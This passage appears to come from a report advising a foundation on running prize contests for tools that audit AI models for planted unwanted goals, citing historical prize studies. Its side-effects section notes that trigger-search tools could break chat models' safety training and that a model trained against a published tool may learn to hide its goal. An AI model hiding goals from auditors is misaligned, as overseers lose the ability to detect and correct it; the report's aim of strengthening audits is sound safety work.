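The longest record comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held contests for new farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched 15,032 entries with British patents. The prize money covered on average only a third of the price of one machine. Doubling the prize money brought in about 7% more entries, while doubling the number of awards at the same average value brought in 23% more, probably because winners used the award to advertise.

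The effect on invention is less clear. Over the century, the prizes had no statistically significant effect on the number of patents. The best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its categories on a fixed three-year schedule and so could not favour whatever was already fashionable. In those years, a gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more patents in its category, while doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more. Some of the medal estimates weaken after controlling for the money offered alongside. The 2011 paper concludes that inventors switching from other categories can't explain the increase, but in the journal version, Brunt and colleagues (2012) accept that such switching explains part of it.

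The foundation could use the rotation to measure its own effect. If it randomly chooses whether unwanted goals or lie detection comes first, it can compare how much work appears on each topic before the second one's turn. Two topics would give only weak evidence, but few contests have produced any evidence of their effect.

Large modern prizes also attract more effort than they pay for. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) describes Fiona Murray's study of a $10 million prize for cars that travel more than 100 miles on the equivalent of a gallon of petrol. The 111 teams together spent far more than the prize, and three of them each spent more than they could win. Many said winning wasn't a significant motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun. The sponsor gets a lot of work cheaply, but much of it is duplicated.

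An auditing tool has a smaller market than a car, so publicity may be worth less to its makers. Still, the foundation should probably spend most of its money on test models and computing rather than prizes. It could offer $100,000 in prizes, up to $500,000 for the 20 teams that make test models, and free computing for entrants who can't afford their own. A larger prize might not attract the best tools. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of awards by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. A company that sells audits could likewise ignore a prize.

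Competitions also take money and work to run. The farming society's trials cost £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and expense was a major reason for cutting them back later. The organisers of the car prize had to split the field into two divisions and add two races after the contest had begun. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) lists the difficulty of writing the specification and the neglected work of governing the contest as two of the three main ways in which practice departs from theory. The organisers of the Stanford contest also had to move its deadline to November from the August date given in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026).

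*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a test of how to divide prize money. The researchers randomly assigned 184 people in a weekend software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes with the same total. About a third of each group submitted something. Judges ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty, although most participants said they would have preferred several prizes. Only 42 entries reached the judges, and the difference in overall quality was not significant.

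The foundation wants new ideas, which favours one large prize. But with a standard error of nearly nine points, a prize for the top score could go to the luckiest of several equally good teams. The foundation should give the whole prize to one team only if its lead is larger than chance would explain, and otherwise split it among the teams that tie.

The number of teams to admit depends on the problem. More entrants mean more chances of an excellent solution, but each has less chance of winning and so less reason to work hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects in 9,661 small programming contests, most with 15 to 20 people. Each additional rival lowered the average score by about five points. The best score fell by 5.5 points per extra rival on problems that drew on one field of knowledge, but rose by about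 two points on problems that combined several fields, where the right approach was less obvious.

There is no obvious way to find unwanted goals, so the contest should be open to everyone. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, a later study of 755 contests by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, found that most entrants do worse with more rivals, although the most skilled do better. Neither study shows what happens when hundreds of teams enter, many with programs written by AI. To discourage frivolous entries, the farming society charged non-members a fee and returned it if the machine was really new, whether or not it won. A refundable deposit would work here too.

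### Side effects

The contest might mainly reward the general ability of the AI agents teams use, rather than better auditing methods. If a tool is an AI agent that questions the model being audited, the easiest way to improve it may be to replace the agent with a newer one. The organisers can measure the two effects separately by giving every team the same agent and rerunning the previous winner's method with it. If the previous winner scored 50% last year and scores 62% with this year's agent, and the new winner scores 66%, then 12 of the 16 points gained come from the newer agent and only 4 from better auditing methods.

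Publishing the tools can also do harm. Revealing the test models' planted goals is safe because nobody uses those models, but the trigger-search methods from the 2023 contest could break the safety training of ordinary chat models. The organisers should give affected developers time to respond before releasing such code. They can't, however, stop a developer from training a model until a published tool no longer reports anything, which might remove the goal or only teach the model to hide it. Auditors should therefore use at least one tool that the developer hasn't had access to.

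Sponsors may make too much of the results. Imagine that one model in ten has an unwanted goal, and that the winning tool finds 70% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a sponsor's model, the chance that the model still has an unwanted goal is

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%

If the tool finds only 30% of natural goals and finds nothing in the model, the chance that the model has an unwanted goal is 7.2%, not much below the original 10%. The sponsor could truthfully say that the best tool found nothing, but not that the model has no unwanted goals. The rules should require anyone who quotes a result to include the tool's success rate on natural goals, or to say that nobody has measured it. Sponsors shouldn't choose the test models or decide which results to publish.

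### When not to hold a contest

A contest is premature if the organisers can't say what success would look like outside the contest. Small controlled experiments like those Hooker proposed are a better use of the money while people still disagree about what counts as a goal.

A competition is also the wrong method if the solution is fairly clear and only a few groups could carry it out, as with making a known verification method faster on graphics chips. Extra rivals would probably lower the best result, and a grant to one or two competent teams would avoid paying for the same work many times. The foundation also shouldn't run a competition if it can afford only one round, because it would have no fresh test for later methods that build on the winning ones.

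If the foundation is unsure, it can pay for a pilot in which four teams plant goals in models and three other teams look for them. If the results depend mostly on which team made the model, the foundation should fund a wider range of test models before offering a prize.
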